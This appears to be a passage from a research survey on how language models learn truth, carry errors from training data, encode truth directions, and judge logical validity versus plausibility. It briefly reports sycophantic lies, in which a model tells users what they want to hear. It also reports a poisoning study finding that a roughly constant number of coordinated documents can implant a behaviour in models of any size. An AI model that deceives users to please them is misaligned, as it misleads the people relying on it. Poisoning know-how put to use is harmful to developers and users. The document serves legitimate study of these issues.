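Researchers had studied a similar problem in classifiers, which are networks that assign labels to examples. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues, 2017) showed that networks can memorise random labels. *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit, Belongie and colleagues, 2017) reported that networks can still learn when a large proportion of the labels are wrong.

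These findings are compatible, because a network can memorise individual errors and still learn the rule that covers everything else. Much of the robustness may come from frequency matching, which favours the correct answer when the errors are scattered. Suppose there are ten possible labels, 20% of the examples have the correct one, and the rest have a label drawn at random from all ten. The correct label then appears on 28% of the examples (the original 20% plus 8% from the random draws), and each wrong label appears on 8%. A classifier that learns these frequencies and reports the most probable label is right every time, although 72% of its training labels were wrong.

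If the other 80% of the examples all carry the same wrong label, the same classifier is wrong every time. Coherent errors also lead a language model to the wrong answer, so research on random label noise is a poor guide to what happens when many people make the same mistake.

### A few documents that agree with each other

In the experiments so far, the training data contained both false and correct solutions to the same problem. A false statement may have no correct counterpart if it appears in a context that the rest of the corpus never covers. It is then all of the training text on that point, even if it is a tiny fraction of the corpus.

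This helps explain a finding by Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025). *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* reported that a roughly constant number of coordinated documents could implant a behaviour in models of different sizes. The number of documents mattered more than their share of the corpus, even though larger models train on more text, which might have been expected to dilute them.

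The finding means that a developer cannot rely on the size of a corpus to cancel the effect of bad text. But an implanted behaviour is not the same as a false belief, and the finding doesn't imply that a few documents could make a model treat 2 + 2 = 5 as true, since a great many correct texts contradict it. The risk of a false belief is greater for obscure subjects, where a handful of pages that agree with each other may be all the training data the model has.

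### Errors that people copy

Real errors are often less random than those in the experiments, because people copy them. If fifty websites copy a misprint, the training text contains the same wrong answer fifty times instead of fifty different ones.

Official corrections make it possible to study such cases. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) compared public training datasets with corrections to European Union law, internet standards and scientific papers. In one legal dataset, 95.5% of the errors that could be checked remained uncorrected. In one of them, the French text of a directive requires employers to keep records for at least one year, while the corrected text requires two. In a sample of web pages, the study found 60 errors in internet standards that were still being copied after they had been reported. Only two of these also appeared in corrected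 form on a page collected after the report.

Gracia then asked five language models 59 questions whose answers depended on a correction. In 57% of cases, the models gave neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. When they gave one of the two, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time (uncertainty range 31% to 60%). This is close to the result for coherent errors in the mathematical experiments, where models showed no preference between one fixed right answer and one fixed wrong answer.

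The resemblance may be a coincidence. Nobody knows how often either version appeared in these five models' training text, or whether the models saw both. The models had also been post-trained, an AI model judged their answers, and there were no control questions about passages that had never needed correction. Results also varied with the type of error. The models chose the erroneous version in 53% of their definite answers about the scope of a law, but in 32% of their other definite answers.

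In a second test, Gracia showed the models both versions side by side and asked which one applied. They picked the corrected text 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly chose whichever came second. When Gracia added the date of each version and marked which was the official correction, those four models were right in at least 99% of cases. They could use information about the source, but they couldn't reliably tell which version was in force from the wording of the law alone.

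The study could not trace the wrong answers to the uncorrected datasets. In one comparison, a legal model whose training collection included the uncorrected acts preferred the erroneous wording in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model it was built from.

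## How can a model come to represent truth without being told what is true?

A model can lower its loss by inferring whether the text it is processing is reliable, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. To use this pattern, the model needs some internal record of whether the statements so far were true, even though nobody has labelled them. In the paper's example, a text calls the moon landing a hoax, and a model that represents this claim as false can raise the probability that the text will also call the Earth flat.

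### Do false statements cluster?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clusters in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which each mention of an event has a label for whether the event happened. They kept 71,274 mentions whose labels were certain, and 2.09% of these were "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certainly false about 0.044% of the time (2.09% squared). The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

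This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, about a third of them on military conflicts. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who added the labels in *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge from the text alone. A "certainly false" event is therefore one that the text presents as not having happened. In the sentence "The garrison did not surrender", the surrender is certainly false, but the sentence may well be true. The figures show that mentions of things that didn't happen cluster together, but we can't tell from this collection whether false claims do too.

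### A toy model with one hidden variable

To work out what a network would learn if the hypothesis were true, Ravfogel and colleagues generated training sequences of four tokens. Each sequence had a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome", where the attributes are capital cities. For each sequence, they first drew a hidden variable T. With probability ρ, T was "true" and both attributes were correct. Otherwise, they picked both attributes at random from the full list. The network received the four tokens but not T.

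Suppose that ρ is 0.8, the list has 1,024 cities and the network has memorised every capital. If it predicts the last token without using T, its best prediction gives the correct capital a probability of just over 0.8 and divides the rest equally among the other cities. If it uses T, it can give the correct capital a probability of 1 in true sequences and every city on the list an equal probability in false ones.

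| Loss on the last token, in bits | True sequences (80%) | False sequences (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network ignores T | 0.32 | 12.31 | 2.72 |
| Network knows T | 0 | 10 | 2.00 |

Knowing T saves 0.72 bits per sequence. As the list of attributes gets longer, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ,

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which for ρ = 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322, or about 0.72. The saving is largest, at one bit, when half the sequences are true. It falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are true and to nothing when they all are.

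The network can infer T by checking the first pair against what it has memorised. If "Paris" follows "France", the sequence is almost certainly true, because a random draw would produce "Paris" only one time in 1,024.

### How the network makes the comparison

The simplest network in the study has one layer, which averages information from all the tokens so far into a vector (a list of numbers). After training, the token "France" adds a component for its stored answer, Paris, and an attribute token such as "Paris" or "Rome" subtracts its own component. The two cancel if the attribute is "Paris", but if it is "Rome", a positive Paris component and a negative Rome component remain, so the vector has a larger magnitude.

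A longer vector does not yet give the model a truth direction, meaning a direction in its internal activations along which true and false statements separate. Finding one requires a linear test, which multiplies each component of a vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear test works at this stage. The vectors for France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so no choice of weights can put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

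The next step, layer normalisation, is a standard operation that rescales every vector to the same length, which makes a linear test possible. Suppose each vector has two fixed components of size 1, one for the current token and one for its position. A true pair leaves nothing else, so the vector's length is √2, and dividing by that length turns the position component into 0.71. A false pair leaves an extra +1 and −1, so the length is 2 and the position component becomes 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 on the position component then separates true pairs from false ones.

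The same rescaling makes the network more confident after a true pair because it enlarges the component for the next stored answer. After a false pair, the vector shrinks more, and the leftover Paris component competes with Rome as the answer for Italy.

In a version where all the parameters were trained, learning had two phases. With 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, the network memorised nearly all the attributes within 1,000 batches of examples, but it still predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty after a false first pair. A linear test began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the network became less confident after a false pair. This order makes sense, since a network can't detect a mismatch before it has learned the right answer, and at 99% the reward for detecting one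 is only 0.08 bits. When every sequence was true, there was no such reward, and this version never developed the separation.

Small networks trained on English sentences, such as ones about where people work, went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues always paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. These experiments show that such co-occurrence is enough to produce a truth direction when the experimenter builds it into the data. Each network learned only one kind of fact, so the experiments don't show that a single direction would cover several kinds.

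### Signs of the same process in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Meta's Llama-3-8B on sentences about which languages people speak. When two false sentences came first instead of true ones, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 4.5. They also computed the average difference between the model's activations on true and on false sentences and added three times that difference to the activations in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the direction influences what the model predicts.

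The hypothesis predicts the drop after false sentences, but so do other explanations. A model that continues any pattern in its prompt would also follow a run of wrong answers with another wrong one.

More direct evidence about pretraining comes from Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers released copies saved at many stages of its training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each copy groups of statements in which the context was either entirely true or entirely false. They measured how often the model's top prediction completed a fact correctly and how well a linear test could tell true contexts from false ones. They scored the linear test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the test ranks every pair backwards.

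| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUC of the linear test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Both measures rose together for most of training, so the phases are much less distinct than in the toy model. But the model's extra uncertainty after false contexts kept growing after its recall of facts levelled off. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation produced the separation in Pythia, where the separation built up gradually over many layers. The incentive they describe may well apply to real models, but real models probably don't use the toy model's mechanism, or at least don't use it alone.

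### Truthful and untruthful sources

Two years earlier, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed a related explanation in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Sources that tend to be truthful resemble each other, for instance in their formal style or the facts they agree on, and a model can learn to treat them as one group, or persona. It then infers from a passage which persona is writing and continues the text as that persona would. Under this hypothesis, the persona connects sources that a model would otherwise have no reason to group together, such as one that is right about medicine and another that is right about history.

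Joshi and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in which every operator had a true and a false meaning. An operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false one (subtraction). Each equation began with the name of its source. The important test used a source that gave three operators their true meanings and never used the fourth in training. If other sources in the corpus were truthful about all four operators, the network also used the fourth operator's true meaning for this source. In a second corpus, each of the other sources was truthful about only two operators. The network then tended to give the false answer for the test source, because the source most like it was wrong about the fourth operator.

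Both corpora contained the true answers, so the result depended on how those answers were distributed among the sources. Every equation here was labeled with the name of its source, as developers can do with real text. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, by contrast, the only clue is whether the first statement is correct.

In the corpus with truthful sources, Joshi and colleagues could also recover both the true and the false answer from the network's activations before it produced either one. Accuracy was at least 79% for every source they tested, compared with less than 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The network seems to compute both answers and then select one to suit the source. If larger models do the same, post-training could make them more truthful by changing which answer they select, without teaching them new facts.

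The evidence from a full-sized model is more mixed. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, a chat model, on true answers to some of the *TruthfulQA* questions. On the remaining questions, which covered unrelated facts, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. But many *TruthfulQA* questions contain a false assumption, so a model can improve by answering "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, the rate rose from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error of about ten points. Training on false answers had a clearer effect on that set, cutting the rate to 31%.

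### Do truth directions survive negation?

Most research on truth directions uses fully trained models. Researchers feed a model simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and record its activations at the final full stop. They fit a linear classifier, usually called a probe, to separate the true statements from the false ones, then test it on other statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers as a control. On statements about animals, their probes had an AUC of 1.0 for the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 for the randomized one, where 0.5 is chance, so the separation between true and false statements comes from training.

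However, a model could pass the same test without separating statements by truth, if it represented only that "Paris" and "France" often occur together. Negated statements distinguish truth from co-occurrence, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true although the two names rarely occur together. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that earlier probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones.

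Bao and colleagues argued that the cause lay more in the models than in the probes. They fitted probes to plain statements on six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. Doing better than chance is a weak test, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

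The result also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a separate probe to each layer of the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted to plain statements had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it classified true statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both plain and negated statements correctly. The early layers appear to represent whether the city and the country belong together, and later layers appear to apply the "not". Layer 12, which Bao and colleagues used for this size of model, is in the middle of this change, so some of the failures they found may come from the choice of layer.

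Models without post-training can represent whether a negated statement is true and still fail to use that information when they answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the pretrained versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. Probes could identify the truth of every negated statement, but both models answered "False" almost every time when asked. The small differences in their answers tracked the truth only weakly in OLMo 2 and ran in the wrong direction in Apertus. A probe fitted to simple statements also gave the negated ones the wrong sign. Post-training on example answers corrected the models' answers, while the probes identified every statement correctly throughout. Pretraining had therefore already taught these models to distinguish true negated statements from false ones, and post-training taught them to report the difference.

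### "And", "or" and counting

In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes that Bao and colleagues fitted to single statements also did better than chance on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three topics. This is weaker evidence of logic than the results on negation, because a probe could succeed even if the model ignored the connective. Suppose the activations reflected only how many of the two statements were true. The probe would then score pairs of true statements highest, as "and" requires, and pairs of false statements lowest, as "or" requires, so it would have a perfect AUC on each set separately. A harder test would mix the two sets, because a pair with one true and one false statement is false when joined by "and" but true when joined by "or".

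Probes do much worse when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe fitted to lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on these statements, while one fitted to lists of five reached 0.82. Probes fitted to sums with one operation also did poorly on sums with two or three. The models had at most 9 billion parameters. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

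Even the wording of the prompt can change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one, so a statement's score along one gave almost no information about its score along the other. But probes fitted to arithmetic transferred better to facts about cities when the prompt contained such a question.

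### One direction or many?

Studies that test probes across subjects disagree about how general truth directions are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transfer between general-knowledge quizzes, but that more specialised fields have their own directions, at right angles to the others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found broader transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes fitted to any one of five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, worked on the other four, but they didn't detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

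A probe fitted to all the types of truth and lying together worked on all of them, which *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes as evidence that general truth directions exist. They may exist, but a model's activations have thousands of components, so a probe can often find some combination of them that fits several datasets at once, even if the model itself doesn't rely on that combination. A direction for true statements also doesn't imply that there is one for valid arguments, such as the toaster argument.

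### When the common answer is false

In the toy model, "true" means only "frequent for this subject". If the program had paired France with Lyon in most sequences, the network would have learned Lyon as the capital and treated "Paris" as a sign of an unreliable text. Likewise, if most documents said that every bird can fly, a field guide that mentions penguins would look unreliable. Krestnikov found that in this situation, training did not filter out coherent errors.

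Co-occurrence could in principle correct a widespread error. If field guides are right about nearly everything else, a model might learn to favor their claims about penguins even when most documents disagree. The toy model doesn't test this, because its errors are random and each sequence contains only two statements. The persona account allows for such a correction, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features identify a truthful persona. If the main feature is a formal style, the model will also treat formally written mistakes as true, such as an uncorrected error in an official legal text.

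Training a model on new text can also change which statements a probe classifies as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models further on invented facts, then applied truth probes to multiple-choice answers. The probes mostly classified answers that matched the invented facts as true. They also did this when the models only saw the invented facts in a prompt, so the probes may partly reflect what fits the context.

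Some evidence suggests that larger models separate truth from popularity. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed with falsehoods that they did not. The direction separating these two groups was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the model's activations represent past belief and truth as different properties. But modern texts presumably describe most of these old beliefs as mistakes, so the true view may also be the most common one in the training text.

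The harder cases are misconceptions that are still common and truths that sound wrong. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on both at successive stages of pretraining. The prompt contained labelled examples that were easy to judge, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and the models were tested on claims like "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is true. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true, so more training did not steadily improve their judgement.

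## Do models judge an argument by its logical form or by how plausible it sounds?

Both logical form and plausibility affect models' judgments. When chat models answer immediately, they recognise valid arguments less reliably if the conclusion is absurd, and many also accept invalid arguments because the conclusion is true. In most models, this bias shrinks greatly when they write out their reasoning first. All the models in these tests had gone through post-training.

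### Four kinds of argument

Most tests of this bias use syllogisms, which are arguments whose two premises and conclusion describe how three groups of things overlap. A syllogism can be valid or invalid, and its conclusion can be plausible or implausible. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) gives an example of each combination.

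| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The two valid examples are valid only if every group has at least one member, as traditional logic assumes. In first-order logic, "all labradors are canines" is true even if there are no labradors, so the premises do not guarantee that any dog exists.

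The content effect measures how much plausibility distorts a model's judgements of validity. If A stands for the share of arguments of a given kind that the model judges correctly, then

CE = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)].

A model that answers "valid" exactly when the conclusion is plausible has a content effect of 1. The content effect is 0 both for a model that judges every argument correctly and for one that calls every argument valid, so it means little without the model's accuracy.

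### Immediate answers and written reasoning

Bertolazzi and colleagues used 1,280 syllogisms, built from ten sets of related terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Each set had a plausible and an implausible version of all 64 types of premise pair. Only 27 of the 64 types allow a valid conclusion, so 42% of the arguments were valid. They tested ten chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, on the 30% of the syllogisms set aside for testing. In one condition the models had to reply with a single word, and in the other they first reasoned step by step.

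| | Qwen2.5-32B, one word | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, one word | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| All arguments | 81.6% | 94.6% | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

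With one-word answers, Qwen2.5-32B did 39 percentage points better on valid arguments when the conclusion was plausible, and 31 points better on invalid arguments when it was implausible. The average of these gaps is the content effect of 0.348. Qwen3-14B made most of its errors on valid arguments with absurd conclusions and seldom accepted an invalid argument because its conclusion was true. (The paper's full list of results has slightly different step-by-step figures for Qwen3-14B, an accuracy of 98.5% and a content effect of 0.017.)

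Even the one-word answers depended heavily on logical form. A model that judged arguments by plausibility alone would get exactly half of the 1,280 right, and one that always answered "invalid" would get 58%. The ten models scored between 76% and 91%.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3-32B, which had a content effect of 0.063 with one-word answers and 0.064 with reasoning. Even without written reasoning, it was less biased than some other models were with it. The Qwen3 models were trained in long written reasoning, which may also have improved their immediate answers, but a comparison between model families can't establish that. Bertolazzi and colleagues also told these models to keep their reasoning short, so longer reasoning might reduce the effect more than these figures show.

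*Thinking in Schemas* (Ranaldi, Ranaldi, Zanzotto and colleagues, 2026) reports that guiding models through a schema substantially reduces the content effect in both large and small models.

### The directions for "valid" and "true"

To find out why plausibility interferes, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the directions that represent judgements of validity and plausibility inside each model. They recorded the model's activations just before it gave its verdict on each argument. For each layer, they calculated a validity vector by subtracting the average activation for arguments the model was about to call invalid from the average for those it was about to call valid. They calculated a plausibility vector in the same way, after showing the model 1,056 conclusions on their own and asking whether each was true or false. Both vectors are based on the model's answers, including its mistakes,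 so the validity vector represents what the model treats as valid.

They then measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two models in the table, it averaged between about 0.5 and 0.64 across the layers where the vectors strongly influenced the answers. For comparison, they calculated a vector for whether a request is harmless and another for whether one term is broader than another, as "dogs" is broader than "labradors". Their similarity to the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13.

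The comparison shows that two tasks do not overlap merely because each has two possible answers. But unlike "harmless" and "broader", "valid" and "true" both express approval of a claim, so some of the overlap may come from a general representation of a claim being right rather than from confusing logic with facts.

To test whether the validity vector affects a model's answers, Bertolazzi and colleagues added it to the activations when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". This reversed nearly every answer in some late layers but had almost no effect in early layers.

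Adding the plausibility vector could also make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity vector could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, a vector from one task reversed more than three quarters of the answers in the other when added at at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, the figure was about half. These results show that the two judgements share some internal processing, but they don't measure how much plausibility normally influences judgements of validity, because two vectors that overlap this much will push the activations in similar directions.

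Models with more similar vectors also tended to be more biased. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect. However, step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so similarity can't fully explain the bias. Perhaps the model has usually worked out the answer in its written reasoning before it gives its verdict, and the activations at that point only reflect the result. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded activations only at the end, and they suggest tracking the two representations throughout the reasoning.

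### Removing the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues also built a debiasing vector for each model. They averaged the activations over all the validity problems, whatever the answer, and subtracted the average over all the true-or-false questions. The vector therefore represents the difference between the two tasks rather than between two answers. Adding it should shift the model's activations away from those typical of judging facts and toward those typical of judging arguments. The vector worked best when they multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single well-chosen layer.

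In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the content effect of one-word answers from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model's errors depended less on plausibility but were almost as common. Written reasoning, by contrast, had raised its accuracy to 94.6%.

In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but it also gives 96.70% as this model's step-by-step accuracy, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

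### Where the confusion might come from

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the training text causes this. Most valid arguments people write are also sound, so a model sees few valid arguments with false premises, like the one about the toasters. Using truth as a sign of validity would then rarely increase the model's loss. They did not test this idea, which would require varying how often valid arguments in the training text have false premises.

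Imitation is another possible cause. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard showed that people, too, often judge an invalid syllogism valid when they believe its conclusion. Next-token training rewards a model for copying this mistake wherever people write it down, as with the pope fallacy. The two explanations could both be true. Adding valid arguments with false premises to the training data would help if such arguments are too rare, but if models are imitating people, we would also need fewer examples of people accepting bad arguments.

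### Logic without plausibility

Syllogisms are a small part of logic, with only 64 types of premise pair. LogicSkills, a test by Rabern and colleagues, uses sentences with relations and several quantifiers, such as "every monkey chased every donkey that chased it". All its formulas belong to a decidable fragment of first-order logic, so the solver Z3 could check the answers. The test has 1,500 problems and scores three skills separately.

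For translation, the model must write a sentence as a formula. Z3 accepts any logically equivalent formula, so "every D is not B" and "there is no D that is B" both count. To test judgements of validity, Rabern and colleagues give the model three to five premises and six possible conclusions, and it must pick all the conclusions that follow and no others. The wrong conclusions mention the same names and properties as the correct ones. In the third task, the model gets an invalid argument in symbols and must construct a countermodel with three objects. Models could reason in writing on the last two tasks but not on translation, which required a bare formula.

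| Model | Validity, English | Validity, nonsense words | Translation, English | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 46% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 84% | 69% | 12% |
| Phi-4 | 73% | 80% | 57% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76% | 81% | 81% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 87% | 72% | 10% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 94% | 96% | 79% | 13% |
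| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 96% | 76% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 95% | 85% | 89% |
| o3 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 99% |

The models judged validity about as well in nonsense words (84.4% on average) as in English (83.0%), so they can follow a logical form when the words mean nothing. This is consistent with the bias that Bertolazzi and colleagues found, because plausibility can have little effect in the English version. Nobody knows whether "Hazel kicked Lewis" is true, so it is neither plausible nor absurd, whereas "some dogs are cats" is absurd.

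In 58% of their wrong answers to validity problems, models named the correct conclusion but added at least one other that did not follow.

Eight of the ten models did far worse at building countermodels than at judging validity. Rabern and colleagues suggest that such models may reach correct verdicts without the checks a logician would use. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a countermodel has to specify every name and property in the argument, and one mistake can make it fail. A person can also see that a conclusion doesn't follow without being able to write a complete counterexample. Still, most of the wrong countermodels were well formed and failed on the logic, typically by making a premise false.

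The remaining two models, Qwen3-32B and o3, were both trained for extended reasoning, and they did well on all three skills. Practice on the separate skills alone may not produce this result. When Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 100,000 translation examples, its translation score rose from 8% to 95%, but its validity score rose only from 37% to 40%.

### Perfect scores in a competition

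A task at SemEval 2026, a language-processing competition, asked entrants to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of how plausible they sounded. The task had versions in English and in twelve languages, with and without irrelevant premises. On the English version without irrelevant premises, at least nine teams judged every argument correctly.

In the systems with these perfect scores, a language model helped to recover each argument's logical form, but a lookup table determined whether that form was valid. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with letters in place of the terms, such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." An ordinary program then looked up the pattern in a list of valid forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score by combining a language model with a lookup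 table.

Without the lookup table, Gemini 3 Flash judged 98.4% of the English arguments correctly. Its content effect was 2.13 on the competition's scale, which runs from 0 to 100. The competition measures the effect differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues. It ignores the sign of each difference in accuracy, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out, and it also counts differences between valid and invalid arguments. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated the average score of a model with no bias at all:

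expected CE ≈ 200 √(a(1 − a) / (πN)),

where a is the model's accuracy and N is the number of arguments in each of the four groups. With an accuracy of 0.984 and about 48 arguments per group, the result is 2.0. Gemini's 2.13 is therefore about what an unbiased model with the same accuracy would get. Kartáč and colleagues compared the competition entries with simulated unbiased models and found that only four showed a larger effect than chance would explain. The ranking also exaggerated small differences. A team with one wrong answer out of 191 received a combined score of 57.7, compared with 100 for a perfect entry.

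At least one of Gemini's supposed errors was arguably correct. Gemini accepted the argument "No bikes are cars; all bikes are vehicles; so some vehicles are bikes." The official answer is "invalid", and Muhamad and colleagues say that Gemini accepted the argument because the conclusion is true. But the organisers assumed, as traditional logic does, that every group has members, and if there are bikes and all of them are vehicles, then some vehicles are bikes. Kartáč and colleagues point out that arguments of this form are logically valid, although they break the traditional rules for the structure of a syllogism. They also found ten plainly wrong labels among 500 training examples. For example, the argument that all animals are flightless, all birds are animals, and therefore no bird can fly was labelled invalid. When a model gets nearly everything right, wrong or disputed labels can account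 for much of its apparent bias.

Gemini did less well when it had to find the logical form in a longer text. When the test used twelve languages and added irrelevant premises, its accuracy fell to 87.0%, and Muhamad and colleagues report that the irrelevant premises often distracted it. The twelve languages alone lowered its accuracy much less, to 96.9%. In one error on the version without irrelevant premises, it read a Spanish phrase meaning "it is not the case that every key is an object" as "no key is an object", and so rejected a valid argument.

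### How far smaller models need help

Kartáč and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in three ways on the training examples. The version that Alibaba trained to reason before answering judged 84% of the arguments correctly by itself, with a content effect of 14.7. When it only translated the arguments into formulas and a theorem prover judged them, accuracy rose to 96% and the content effect fell to 2.3. When the model judged the finished formulas itself, accuracy was only 79% and the content effect was 20.2.

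Formulas unexpectedly made the model do worse, possibly because they kept the original words as predicate names, so "bird" and "animal" still revealed the subject of the argument. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, replaced real terms with abstract placeholders in some of their training examples, and their 7-billion-parameter model then reached 96.3% accuracy.

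Qwen3-4B's results suggest that written reasoning may not fully remove the content effect. In tests by Bertolazzi and colleagues, the model's content effect was only 0.003 when it reasoned step by step. The two experiments used different syllogisms, prompts and measures, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they show that a near-zero effect on one set of problems may not carry over to another.

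### When the reasoning itself contains bad steps

A model can reach a correct verdict through invalid steps. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the steps by giving models 900 problems, each with its premises and conclusion, and asking for as many different proofs as they could write. The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than those in LogicSkills. A language model translated each step into a formula, and a theorem prover checked whether it followed from the premises cited for it. Many of the failures occurred when models worked towards the known conclusion and invented an intermediate statement to fill a gap in the proof.

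Language models were also imperfect at detecting such steps. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human experts on the validity of 86% of individual steps, even when it had reference proofs to compare them with. A translating model combined with a theorem prover agreed with the experts on 99%, without reference proofs. So a recent model can judge simple syllogisms almost perfectly but still accept an invalid step in a longer proof that reads well.

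The available tests do not show how much the strongest models depend on written reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared answers with and without it, but only in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Rabern and colleagues tested o3, which could reason at length before judging an argument. To measure this dependence, researchers would need to give the same strong model arguments with absurd conclusions and compare its answers with and without written reasoning. Running the test on copies saved before and after post-training would also show at which stage the model learned to judge by form.

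## Does training on logic problems teach the rules of logic?

Training on logic problems can teach a model to derive correct conclusions from premises it has never seen. But logic problems contain statistical clues to their answers, so a near-perfect score on problems like the training ones doesn't show that the model has learned the rules. The most convincing results come from models that also trained on written-out derivations and then succeeded on different kinds of problems.

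### Near-perfect scores that did not carry over

In 2020 Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson reported that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could imitate a program that applies rules to facts. Their models also solved problems that needed longer chains of reasoning than any in the training data.

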